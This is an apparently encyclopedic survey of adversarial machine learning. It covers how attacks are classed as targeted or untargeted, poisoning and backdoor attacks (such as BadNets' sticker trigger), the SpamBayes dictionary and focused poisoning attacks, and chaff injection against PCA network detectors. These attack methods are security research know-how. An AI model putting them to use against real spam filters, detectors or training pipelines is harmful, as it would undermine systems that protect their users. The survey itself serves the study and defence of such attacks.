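# Untargeted poisoning and evasion attacks on machine learning, and why attackers use them

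## What makes an attack on a learning system targeted or untargeted?

In an untargeted attack on a machine-learning system, the attacker tries to cause errors in general rather than on particular inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker has in mind one input or a small set of them, such as an email that must get past a spam filter or a face that a camera must fail to recognise. Much of the literature uses "indiscriminate" for "untargeted". The distinction combines several choices that an attacker makes separately, and researchers have not agreed on which of those choices "targeted" describes.

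Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail; an image classifier may have a thousand classes. Nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. Developers collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and run a learning algorithm on this training set. The algorithm searches a family of functions $F$ for the one whose answers fit the labels best, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

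$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that is zero for a right answer and grows as answers get worse. The developers then check the trained function on examples they kept out of training, and use it on new, unlabeled inputs. Researchers call everything after training, including this check, "test time". The method usually rests on the assumption that new inputs will statistically resemble the training examples, and an attacker can break that assumption by tampering with either the training examples or the new inputs.

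Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses how to corrupt the training data, the data the trained classifier will receive, or both. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model makes errors. For example, a spammer might send doctored messages in the hope that the filter will retrain on them. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when a spammer misspells the words that give spam away. A backdoor attack combines elements of both. The attacker plants a behaviour during training that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later supplies inputs that contain it.

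### Three axes

Barreno and colleagues (2006) proposed sorting attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues developed the scheme more fully in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

Influence concerns what the attacker can change. A causative attack alters the training data, and an exploratory attack does not. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) equate these with poisoning and evasion, respectively. This is roughly right, although the 2006 definition of "exploratory" also included attackers who only probe a system to learn about it.

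Security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity attack, harmful inputs pass as harmless (false negatives) while the system otherwise works normally. In an availability attack, errors become so frequent that the system is no longer useful to its legitimate users. The 2006 paper counted both false negatives and false positives as such errors, while the 2010 paper emphasized false positives, as when a filter throws away real mail. Huang and colleagues added a privacy violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information without necessarily causing any errors.

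Specificity concerns how narrowly the attacker aims, from one particular input at the targeted end to a broad class of inputs at the indiscriminate end. An attacker's position on one axis does not fix the position on the others, so (leaving privacy aside) there are eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated them with attacks on the users of a spam filter:

| Influence and violation | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
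|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train it to pass any one of many variants of the message |
| Causative, availability | Mis-train it to block one legitimate message | Mis-train it to block much of the legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try disguises on many messages and use whatever gets through |
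| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes, for instance across an organisation |

The attacker floods the victim's inbox by sending out spam with the victim's address forged as the sender. Bounced messages, out-of-office notices and angry replies then go to the victim, until finding the real mail takes too much effort. This attack hardly involves the classifier, and according to the 2010 paper, attacks of this class on the learning component itself are uncommon.

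The same paper gives specificity a mathematical reading. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the finished classifier faces, and add up what its decisions cost the defender:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

The cost $C$ is high for only a small number of inputs in a targeted attack, and over a broad range of inputs in an indiscriminate one. The formula also allows cases in between, since the attacker may care about one message, every message from a certain firm, all mail in a certain language, or all mail. Huang and colleagues, like the 2006 paper, call specificity "a continuous spectrum" but sort attacks into two groups for simplicity. Most later authors have done the same, which makes borderline cases hard to classify.

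### Victim, input and wrong output

The flooded inbox fits the scheme awkwardly. Barreno and colleagues remark that it makes no sense to call this attack targeted at a specific message, since it necessarily affects the entire inbox. The attacker does, however, pick a specific person. An attacker can therefore fix the victim and leave the input open. In another of their examples, an unscrupulous merchant wants an intrusion detector to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store, and doesn't care which customers' connections are blocked. An attacker can also fix the input and leave the victim open, as a spammer does when he has one advertisement to deliver and will accept any reader.

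Biggio and Roli define targeted and indiscriminate attacks by both the samples they aim at and the victims they harm. A targeted attack aims at a specific set of samples to harm a given user or service, while an indiscriminate attack aims at any sample to harm any user or service. Combining the two criteria is often harmless because choosing a victim also narrows the samples, as one person's mail is a subset of all mail. It still helps to identify whether the attacker chose the samples or the victim.

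An attacker can also leave open which wrong answer the classifier gives. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for this choice. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants an input to be assigned to one particular wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do. For poisoning, the paper expresses the difference as a change in what the attacker optimises. The error-generic attacker tries to maximise the poisoned model's loss on clean validation data with their true labels. The error-specific attacker replaces those labels with the wrong labels the attacker wants the model to produce, then tries to minimise the loss.

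The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when there are only two classes. A classifier with $K$ classes can be wrong about an input in $K-1$ ways, which is 999 for an image classifier with a thousand classes and one for a filter that labels mail as either spam or legitimate. Pushing a message away from "legitimate" therefore means pushing it towards "spam". This is why error specificity was unnecessary in the early taxonomy. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to two classes and left the rest to future work, even though SpamBayes, the filter they experimented on, has a third label for messages it is unsure about.

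The meaning of "targeted" changed as attention moved from spam to images. In another survey, *Security Matters* (2018), Li, Li and colleagues report that a targeted attack now commonly means one where the attacker chooses the output class, whereas in the older taxonomy it meant one where the attacker chooses the input. Biggio and Roli reject the newer usage in a footnote because it invites confusion with the older one. They use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for inputs, and "specific" and "generic" for errors.

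It is easy to see why "targeted" moved from one sense to the other. Someone who alters a photograph to fool a classifier has already chosen the input, so only the output class is left to specify. A poisoner also has to consider which inputs to attack, because a change to the training data can affect every later input. Both senses can therefore appear in a single document. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen samples, but in its chapter on evasion "targeted" means that the attacker selects the output class. It lists DeepFool, a method for finding a small change that moves an image into some other class, as an untargeted attack. In Biggio and Roli's terms, DeepFool is error-generic, but it is also fully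 targeted when someone runs it on one chosen image. A universal perturbation, one fixed change that causes errors when added to most inputs, is untargeted in the older sense too.

### A backdoor, a subgroup and a whole class

Definitions that work for attacks on one email and on all email may not cover attacks on some of it. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) offers a helpful notation, which describes a poisoning attack by two distributions of inputs: $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$, on which the attacker wants the model to fail, and $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$, on which the model should stay as accurate as before. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, a targeted attack puts a few points in $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ and everything else in $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$. An attack on the model's overall performance has $\mathcal{D}_{targ} = \mathcal{D}$, with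 no inputs on which the attacker needs to preserve accuracy.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to get every ordinary input right, so $\mathcal{D}_{clean} = \mathcal{D}$, and to get the same inputs wrong once they carry the trigger, so $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ is all of $\mathcal{D}$ with the trigger added. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a classifier of American street signs was trained to label stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a special sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than one percent.

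*Fragile Giants* (2024), a study of attacks on subgroups, counts backdoors as a prominent example of targeted attacks, citing Gu and colleagues. Yet the attacker who planted the trigger had not chosen a particular stop sign. It seems more accurate to say that the attacker postpones the choice of input until test time, then makes it by putting a sticker on a sign. This requires the ability to alter inputs at test time as well as training data.

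Attacks also differ in whether the attacker chooses the wrong output. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor targeted if it produces a chosen wrong class and untargeted if it merely produces errors. They also considered a victim who downloads a backdoored network and retrains it for a new task. In that case, the attacker's goal was only to make triggered inputs get a different answer from the one a network without the backdoor would give. When they retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25 percent on average.

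An attack on a subgroup is designed to fall between indiscriminate and targeted attacks. Like an indiscriminate attack, it harms members of the group that the attacker has never seen, but it spares everyone outside the group, as a targeted attack would. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance, and they try to make the model fail only on those inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 126 poisoned examples produced a 74 percent error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to that of a clean model. On a set of face images, 29 poisoned examples raised the error in one subpopulation by 50 percent.

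Sources differ on how to classify subpopulation poisoning, which aims to cause errors on a subgroup of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues call it an interpolation between targeted and untargeted attacks. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats those two as extremes and the subgroup as the more realistic objective. The NIST taxonomy classifies subpopulation poisoning as targeted. The first two descriptions seem better than NIST's, because the attacker does not need to know any of the individual inputs that will fail, and in practice that knowledge separates the harder attack from the easier one.

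The subgroup under attack can be as large as a whole class. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) presents two such attacks on image classifiers. In one, the poisoned model misclassifies images from a "victim" class but keeps its accuracy on the others. The paper's example is a military classifier that no longer recognises missiles. If there are ten equally common classes, the attacker wants a tenth of all inputs to be misclassified. The attack is selective because it singles out one class, but it is indiscriminate within that class because the attacker isn't after any particular image.

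In the other attack, the model assigns all or most inputs to one "supplanter" class, so that it classifies both birds and planes as missiles. The attack isn't limited to particular inputs, but the output is fixed, so it is untargeted in the older sense and targeted in the newer one. This shows that the two senses are independent. Zhao and Lao call the supplanter attack "error-generic" and the victim attack "error-specific", which is nearly the reverse of how Muñoz-González and colleagues use those terms, so readers comparing papers in this field have to check the definitions each time.

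### Why "untargeted" and "availability" are different notions

Many authors treat indiscriminate attacks and availability attacks as the same thing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, titles its section on the subject "Indiscriminate (Availability) Poisoning Attacks". The two are the same in the cases that such surveys mostly cover, where an attacker lowers the overall accuracy of an image classifier. An image of a cat is neither harmful nor harmless, so the idea of a false negative doesn't really apply, and an attack on overall accuracy is an attack on usefulness.

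In security applications, an untargeted attack can compromise a system's integrity without affecting its availability. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues gave "any false negative" as their example of an indiscriminate goal. Suppose an intruder has a hundred exploits to try against a detector and does not mind which one gets through. No input is singled out, and one success is enough. The detector still catches the other ninety-nine, and its owner may notice nothing.

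An intruder wants at least one error, while a saboteur who wants to make the detector useless needs a great many. The taxonomy puts both at the indiscriminate end because neither cares which inputs the detector gets wrong. For indiscriminate causative attacks, the 2006 paper's summary gives the integrity goal as permitting at least one intrusion and the availability goal as creating enough errors to make the learner unusable.

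An availability attack can also be targeted. The 2006 paper's table includes attacks that make the system unusable for one person or service, and Muñoz-González and colleagues state that a denial of service may be targeted or indiscriminate. An availability attack can also work without causing wrong answers. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which slows a model's responses without changing its classification error. An indiscriminate attack, in turn, may be too weak to violate availability. For example, if poisoned data lower a classifier's accuracy from 95 percent to 93 without singling anything out, most users will carry on as before.

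The NIST taxonomy has no separate axis for specificity, and the way it sorts attacks reflects the merger of the two notions. Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. They sort attacks on predictive systems by stage (training or deployment) and by type of violation (availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise). For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on a model's use. They also classify attackers by what they control (training data, labels, the model, its source code, test inputs, or only the ability to send queries) and by how much they know.

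There are four kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all samples. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a small number of samples, and backdoor poisoning changes them on samples that contain a trigger. NIST treats both of these as integrity violations. In model poisoning, the attacker pursues any of these goals by tampering with the model's parameters directly. Evasion also counts as an integrity violation.

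This arrangement has no obvious place for untargeted integrity poisoning. NIST's chapter on availability poisoning includes an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to overlook real attacks later. On Barreno and colleagues' axes, this is clearly an integrity attack, since it produces false negatives and leaves the plant's normal operation undisturbed. Listing it under availability poisoning is harmless for most purposes, but a defender who watches only for a fall in overall accuracy could miss the attack.

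### How attackers come to leave the input open

Some attackers make broader attacks because they don't know enough to target a single input. To poison a model against one input, the attacker has to know that input while the model is still in training, an assumption that Jagielski and colleagues call "not always realistic". Cinà and colleagues found that some published attacks depend on knowing the test samples in advance, which earlier work had not made explicit. For example, a firm that wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid, but can't guess how the bid will be worded, may have to try to block the rival's mail in general.

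Other attackers have a specific target in mind but lack the control that a targeted attack requires. A backdoor is useless to an attacker who cannot add the trigger to an input at test time. In many settings, the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels, or can publish data without knowing whether anyone will collect it.

Other attackers aim to cause general damage. For example, if a spam filter discards enough real mail, its user will probably switch it off, and then every spam message arrives.

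## What can an attacker do who does not know which input to aim at?

In 2002 Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical spam filters, argued that spammers' ignorance would protect the filters' users. To disguise an advertisement, a spammer has to add words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These words differ from person to person, and the spammer has no way to find them out. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes this argument and reports a test that supports it. When Graham-Cumming padded a spam message with random words, only 0.04 percent of the altered copies got past the filter.

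Graham was writing about evasion, where a wrong guess about the recipient's vocabulary doesn't help the spammer. A poisoner who wants the filter to block legitimate mail has an easier task, because he can guess every word at once and the wrong guesses do him little harm. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd tried a version of this in 2004. By Graham-Cumming's account, they added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision, the share of messages labelled spam that are spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

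Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, developed the idea into a general account of how much knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, and treated uninformed and well-informed attackers as two cases of the same problem.

### One objective, two attacks

The victim in the study retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps every week, on the mail received. The attacker can send emails that end up in the training set. He can write anything in the body but can't freely choose the headers, and the victim will always label his emails as spam. The attack needs that label, and even a careful user who labels everything by hand will apply it, because the emails really are unsolicited messages from a stranger.

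Suppose the attacker sends a single email $a$. The victim adds it to the training set, retrains, and then receives a legitimate email $m$. SpamBayes records only which words an email contains and ignores their order and number. (Its "words" include other strings of characters, such as parts of web addresses.) The attacker's knowledge of $m$ can therefore take the form of a distribution $p$, which gives the probability that each word will appear in it. SpamBayes assigns every message a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). If $I_a(m)$ is the score of $m$ after training on $a$, the attacker wants

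$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\left[ I_a(m) \right]$$

This objective applies whether the attacker knows the exact text of the next email or only that it will be in English; only $p$ differs between the two cases.

The solution rests on two observations about the filter. Adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker can therefore consider each word separately, and adding a word may strengthen the attack but cannot weaken it.

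If the attacker knows nothing, $p$ is uniform over all possible emails, and the best attack email contains every possible word. Nobody could send such an email, but a whole English dictionary is a fair approximation, so Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack. If the attacker knows the next email exactly, $p$ assigns probability 1 to each word in it and 0 to every other word. The attacker can then drop the other words, which contribute nothing, and the result is called the focused attack.

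The email with every word in it is optimal whether or not the attacker knows the target. Leaving words out doesn't raise the target's score, but it lets an informed attacker send a shorter email that disturbs less of the victim's other mail. In this model, an attacker who doesn't know the target can still hit it, but only by hitting everything else as well. The firm that wants to suppress a rival's bid could send an email containing the whole dictionary, and the filter might well catch the bid. That would be a poor way to hide one email, because a victim who misses that much mail will go looking for it and find the bid.

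Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, later corrected the argument's claim that raising a word's score never lowers the score of the message. This holds only "for most tokens". SpamBayes scores a message on at most 150 of its words, choosing those with scores farthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing one word's score can therefore change which words count, and in unusual cases raising it lowers the message's score. As a result, the two attacks are optimal only for a simplified version of the problem. Solving the original exactly would generally require exact knowledge of future messages. The correction matters little for the experiments, because they measured the attacks' effect on the real filter.

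### How a hundred emails change a filter

SpamBayes computes a raw score for each word $w$ from four counts over the training set: the number of spam emails $N_S$, the number of legitimate emails $N_H$, and the numbers of each that contain $w$, $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$.

$$P(w) = \frac{r_S}{r_S + r_H}, \qquad r_S = \frac{N_S(w)}{N_S}, \qquad r_H = \frac{N_H(w)}{N_H}$$

Here $r_S$ is the share of spam that contains the word and $r_H$ is the share of legitimate mail that does.

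In an inbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a fairly rare word might appear in 5 of the spam emails (0.1 percent) and 50 of the legitimate ones (1 percent). Its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails that contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, or about 2.1 percent, and its score rises to about 0.68. If the attack emails also contain a common word that appears in 1,000 of the original spam emails and 2,500 of the legitimate ones, that word's score only rises from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack raises the share of spam containing each word by no more than two percentage points, which is a large increase from 0.1 percent but a small one from 20 percent.

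These figures leave out smoothing. SpamBayes pulls each raw score towards a neutral value $b$, and pulls harder when it has seen the word in fewer emails, $N(w)$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\, b + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\, P(w)$$

By default $s = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so a word seen only once, in a spam email, scores 0.75 instead of 1. Smoothing would change the results for the two words above by less than 0.01.

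A single altered word rarely changes the label of a message, because SpamBayes combines the scores of all the words that count. It uses Fisher's method, a way of pooling independent significance tests:

$$I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}, \qquad S = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2 \sum_{w} \ln f(w)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words that count, $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $H$ is the same expression as $S$ with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. By default the filter labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

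For example, if we again leave out smoothing, a legitimate email in which twenty words count, each with a score of 0.09, has an overall score of practically zero. If the attack raises one of those words to 0.68, the email's score barely changes, and raising ten brings it only to 0.04, so an attacker who corrupted only a few words would achieve almost nothing. Raising fifteen words brings the email's score to 0.48, and raising all twenty brings it to 0.86, close to the threshold for spam.

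Huang and colleagues explain the success of the dictionary attack by how often different words are used. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its popularity rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so most words in a language are rare. Common words appear so often in clean mail that their scores are stable, but the scores of rare words are easy to corrupt. Any particular rare word is unlikely to turn up in the next email, but that email will probably contain several rare words. An attacker who has corrupted all the rare words doesn't need to predict which ones will appear.

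### What the experiments found

Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, which combines released mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. For the dictionary attack, they drew inboxes of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and tested each filter on mail kept out of its training set. They compared the ideal attack, which covers every word, with two lists that an attacker could obtain. One was the 98,568-word dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a sample of posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

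Attack emails built from the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail when there were 101 of them, 1 percent of the enlarged training set. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate. The ideal attack soon made SpamBayes label all legitimate mail as spam.

The Usenet list is shorter than the Aspell dictionary but did considerably more damage, because it contains slang and misspellings that people also use in email. In his dissertation, Nelson counted about 26,600 of the Usenet words in the email collection, against about 16,100 of the Aspell words. He also tried only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, and these still made the filter unusable at 1 percent. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim, but something about how people write, can therefore use an email about a quarter as long. In the model,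 this attacker replaces the uniform $p$ with a rough estimate of the real one.

The figure of 1 percent counts messages, so it understates how much text the attacker supplies. The paper acknowledges that 204 attack emails, or 2 percent of the messages, contain 6.4 times as many words as the whole original inbox with the Usenet list, and 7 times as many with Aspell. At that rate, an attacker who controls 1 percent of the messages has written about three quarters of the words in the training set. Mason (2008), one of the people behind the 2004 attack, noticed this weakness. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from each one.

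Mason also wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the 2004 report. That is one practitioner's impression, and Nelson's dissertation offers some contrary evidence by reproducing four real emails that resemble dictionary or focused attacks. The emails advertise nothing, and three consist largely of rare words, each used once. But nobody knows what their senders intended, and spammers also used random words to get past filters, so the resemblance is weak evidence of deliberate poisoning.

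The focused attack needs far fewer words. To test it, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. They sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. (This is 6 percent of the original training emails, though the paper says 16 percent.) When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words, SpamBayes changed its label on 60 percent of the targets.

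Such partial knowledge goes a long way because the gain from a right guess is much larger than the loss from a missed word. In an inbox of 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate emails, a word that appears in 5 of the former and 50 of the latter scores 0.09. If 300 attack emails contain it, its score rises to 0.84. If they don't, the score slips to 0.08, because the word now appears in a smaller share of the spam. (The claim that words do not affect one another's scores is true of adding a word to an attack email, but sending another email does slightly lower the score of every word left out of it.)

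The strength of the focused attack is less certain than the paper's headline figures suggest. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, Nelson and colleagues found that SpamBayes misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a dissertation finished about a month later, reports nearly 100 percent for the same number of emails and share of known words. Barreno averaged over 200 runs and used a somewhat different set-up. Both sets of results rest on 20 target emails at a time, and both show that the attack gets stronger as the attacker learns more.

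An attacker who knows which words to target can send shorter emails, and can also corrupt words that the dictionary attack would miss, such as the names of a rival firm's products and employees, which no dictionary contains. The attack is also harder to detect. In a preliminary test, a defence called RONI, which discards training emails that hurt the filter's accuracy, caught every dictionary email but could not tell focused emails from ordinary spam. Barreno lists how to measure the value of information to an attacker as an open problem, and suggests that one place to start is to plot the attack's success against how many of the words the attacker knows.

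An attacker may also be able to learn more about where to aim before he attacks. In 2004 Graham-Cumming sent a single user 10,000 spam messages padded with random words and tracked which ones arrived, using remote images that reveal when someone opens a message. The results gave him a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. He considered the method impractical, and blocking remote images defeats it, but the experiment shows that $p$ need not stay uniform if the attacker receives feedback.

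### An uninformed attacker with a target

Some attackers who know little still make targeted attacks. When the same researchers studied a detector that watches for unusual surges of traffic on a large computer network, even the least informed attacker had a definite target.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Each measurement $y$ is a list of traffic volumes, one for every link in the network, measured relative to their averages. The detector treats variation along the main directions, the columns of a matrix $P$, as normal. It raises an alarm when what is left over is too large:

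$$\lVert y - P P^{\top} y \rVert^2 > \text{threshold}$$

The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that will flood one route through the network, and wants the detector to miss it. While the detector is gathering training data, the attacker sends extra, meaningless traffic ("chaff") along that route. This makes the traffic there more variable, so PCA aligns one of its main directions more closely with the route, and a later flood looks like normal variation to the detector.

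Huang and colleagues describe three versions of this attacker. The uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic and adds chaff at random. The locally informed attacker can see the volume on the link where the chaff enters the network. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but the case shows how bad the attack could get. All three add chaff along the route they intend to flood, and Huang and colleagues call the attack targeted.

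The locally informed attacker raised the chance of escaping detection from 3.67 to 28 percent by adding chaff that increased average traffic on the links by 10 percent. In an early report on the same work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controls a single node of the network could raise that chance up to sixfold.

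The uninformed attacker doesn't know the system's present state, which makes his attack less efficient but not broader. The spammer with a dictionary doesn't know the future input, whereas the network attacker does because he will create it himself. The same is true of most integrity attacks, since an intruder knows his own exploit and a spammer knows his own advertisement. In an availability attack, someone else usually writes the input that the attacker wants the system to reject. Not knowing the input is therefore mainly a problem for attackers who want to block things, who may have to resort to a dictionary.

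### Not knowing which targets are within reach

An attacker who knows which input he wants the model to get wrong may still not know whether poisoning can achieve it. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested an earlier method of poisoning image classifiers on 20 photographs of aeroplanes. The success rate varied widely between photographs, and it depended more on the photograph than on the choice of classes.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the variation on a larger scale. They tried to make a classifier assign each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes to each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. The attacker knew the clean training data, the model's design and how the victim would train it, and replaced 1 percent of the training set with correctly labelled images altered too slightly for a person to notice.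 Xu and colleagues repeated each attack eight times with different random starting points.

The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but few individual attacks had a rate close to that. Nearly 59 percent of them succeeded every time, while about 17 percent succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. An attacker who has to hit one particular image can't tell from the average which group an attack on it will fall into.

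Much of the difference comes from how reliably a clean model classifies the image. Xu and colleagues train a clean model from $M$ random starting points, with $N$ passes through the training data each time, and check its prediction for the target image $x_t$ after every pass. If $c$ of the $MN$ predictions are correct, the image's "ergodic prediction accuracy" (EPA) is $c/(MN)$. Images that the model classifies correctly from early in training are harder to poison. Among aeroplane images, attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 50 with the highest EPA and 94 percent of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

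More poison doesn't fully make up for a bad choice of target. In a test with ten hard and ten easy images, attacks on the hard ones succeeded 64 percent of the time when the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training data, and 73 percent of the time with 5 percent. Attacks on the easy ones succeeded 70 percent of the time with 0.1 percent. To reach 70 percent on the hard ones, the attacker needed 1.5 percent, fifteen times as much.

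An outsider would usually struggle to find out in advance which inputs are easy to attack. Calculating EPA for CIFAR-10 took 100 training runs on the clean data, which few outsiders have. An outsider might be able to see the finished model's confidence in the correct label, but that is no substitute for EPA. In one comparison, attacks succeeded on 47 percent of the hard images and 91 percent of the easier ones, although the model's average confidence was above 99.8 percent for both groups.

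A second measure, the poisoning distance, needs only the weights $w$ of a clean model. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss when the target carries the wrong label $y_p$ that the attacker wants, the distance is the smallest single step that produces the error:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

This measure helps to predict which wrong class will be easiest to obtain. For images of ships, the average success rate ranged from 67 percent for the hardest wrong class to 93 percent for the easiest. But the measure is sometimes misleading, as it was for horses.

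Even an attacker with full access would often have to guess which images are easiest to poison. In a random sample of 200 aeroplane images, the correlation between EPA and the success of the main attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, EPA did not predict success consistently, and in one test the images that should have been easiest to poison were the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that training was erratic because the model had too few examples of each class.

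Xu and colleagues draw lessons for people who evaluate attacks and defend against them, but do not study how attackers would respond. A natural response seems to be to become less specific about the target or the wrong label. An attacker who insists on one image and one wrong label may have picked a hard combination. If any of a dozen images will do, or any wrong label, a single hard case no longer decides the outcome, and the attack is closer to an indiscriminate or error-generic one. This takes more poison, or leaves less of it for each target. The gain may also be smaller than the success rates suggest, because the easiest targets include images that a clean model usually gets wrong anyway. For example, attacks on one photograph of a car succeeded 99 percent of the time, and its EPA was under 3 percent.

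## What happens when the attacker cannot choose which training data to alter?

A spammer can write anything he likes in his own emails, but he can't change the mail his victim gets from other people. Every attacker who poisons training data faces some limit like this, and the limits vary by system.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two models. In the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a few training examples and none over the rest. This fits a spam filter, where the attacker mainly wants to limit how many emails he has to send. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only slightly. This fits the network detector described above, where each training example records the traffic on 54 links during one slice of time. The attacker can't insert an extra slice of time, and he can't fully control what a slice contains, because it includes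 other people's traffic. He can only add his own traffic, up to the capacity of the links.

A single word has little effect on SpamBayes, but the spammer can put many thousands of words in one email. The network attacker has only 54 numbers to work with, though he can change some of them by a large amount. He can also do this gradually, in what Huang and colleagues call a "boiling frog" attack, by adding a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. The detector retrains weekly, after removing whatever it flagged as suspicious, so each week's chaff makes the next week's larger amount look normal. When the chaff grew by 5 or 15 percent a week, the attacker's chance of evading detection rose markedly within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks to have the same effect, but was stealthier.

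An attacker may also control only one class of examples. Outsiders can usually create only harmful examples, so Huang and colleagues considered whether a spammer could trick a victim into mislabeling messages. They thought it would be hard to get someone to label spam as legitimate, but easier to get someone to label a strange but harmless message as spam. They therefore dropped integrity attacks that needed spam labeled as legitimate and built attacks that block real mail. This limit restricts attackers less when a webmail service learns from all its users, since some may be spammers who mislabel messages on purpose. It doesn't apply to the network detector, which trains on unlabeled data.

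An attacker may be able to control only some features of an example. The sender of an email, for instance, can't fully control its route or arrival time, and can't control what mail servers add to it on the way.

These limits shape the attack and sometimes restrict the kind of harm it can do, but the attacker can still pick a target. The dictionary attack and the focused attack both rely on emails that the victim labels as spam, and the network attacker targets a single route even though he can only make slight changes. Being unable to choose which examples to alter seems a more serious handicap.

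### When chance picks the examples

In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed a model in which chance decides which training examples the attacker controls. Kearns and Li (1993) worked out its consequences in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner asks for a training example, it gets a genuine one with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$, the malicious error rate, an adversary supplies the example instead. The adversary knows the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li had faulty equipment in mind as much as sabotage, since a transmission line may fail rarely but garble the data unpredictably when it does.

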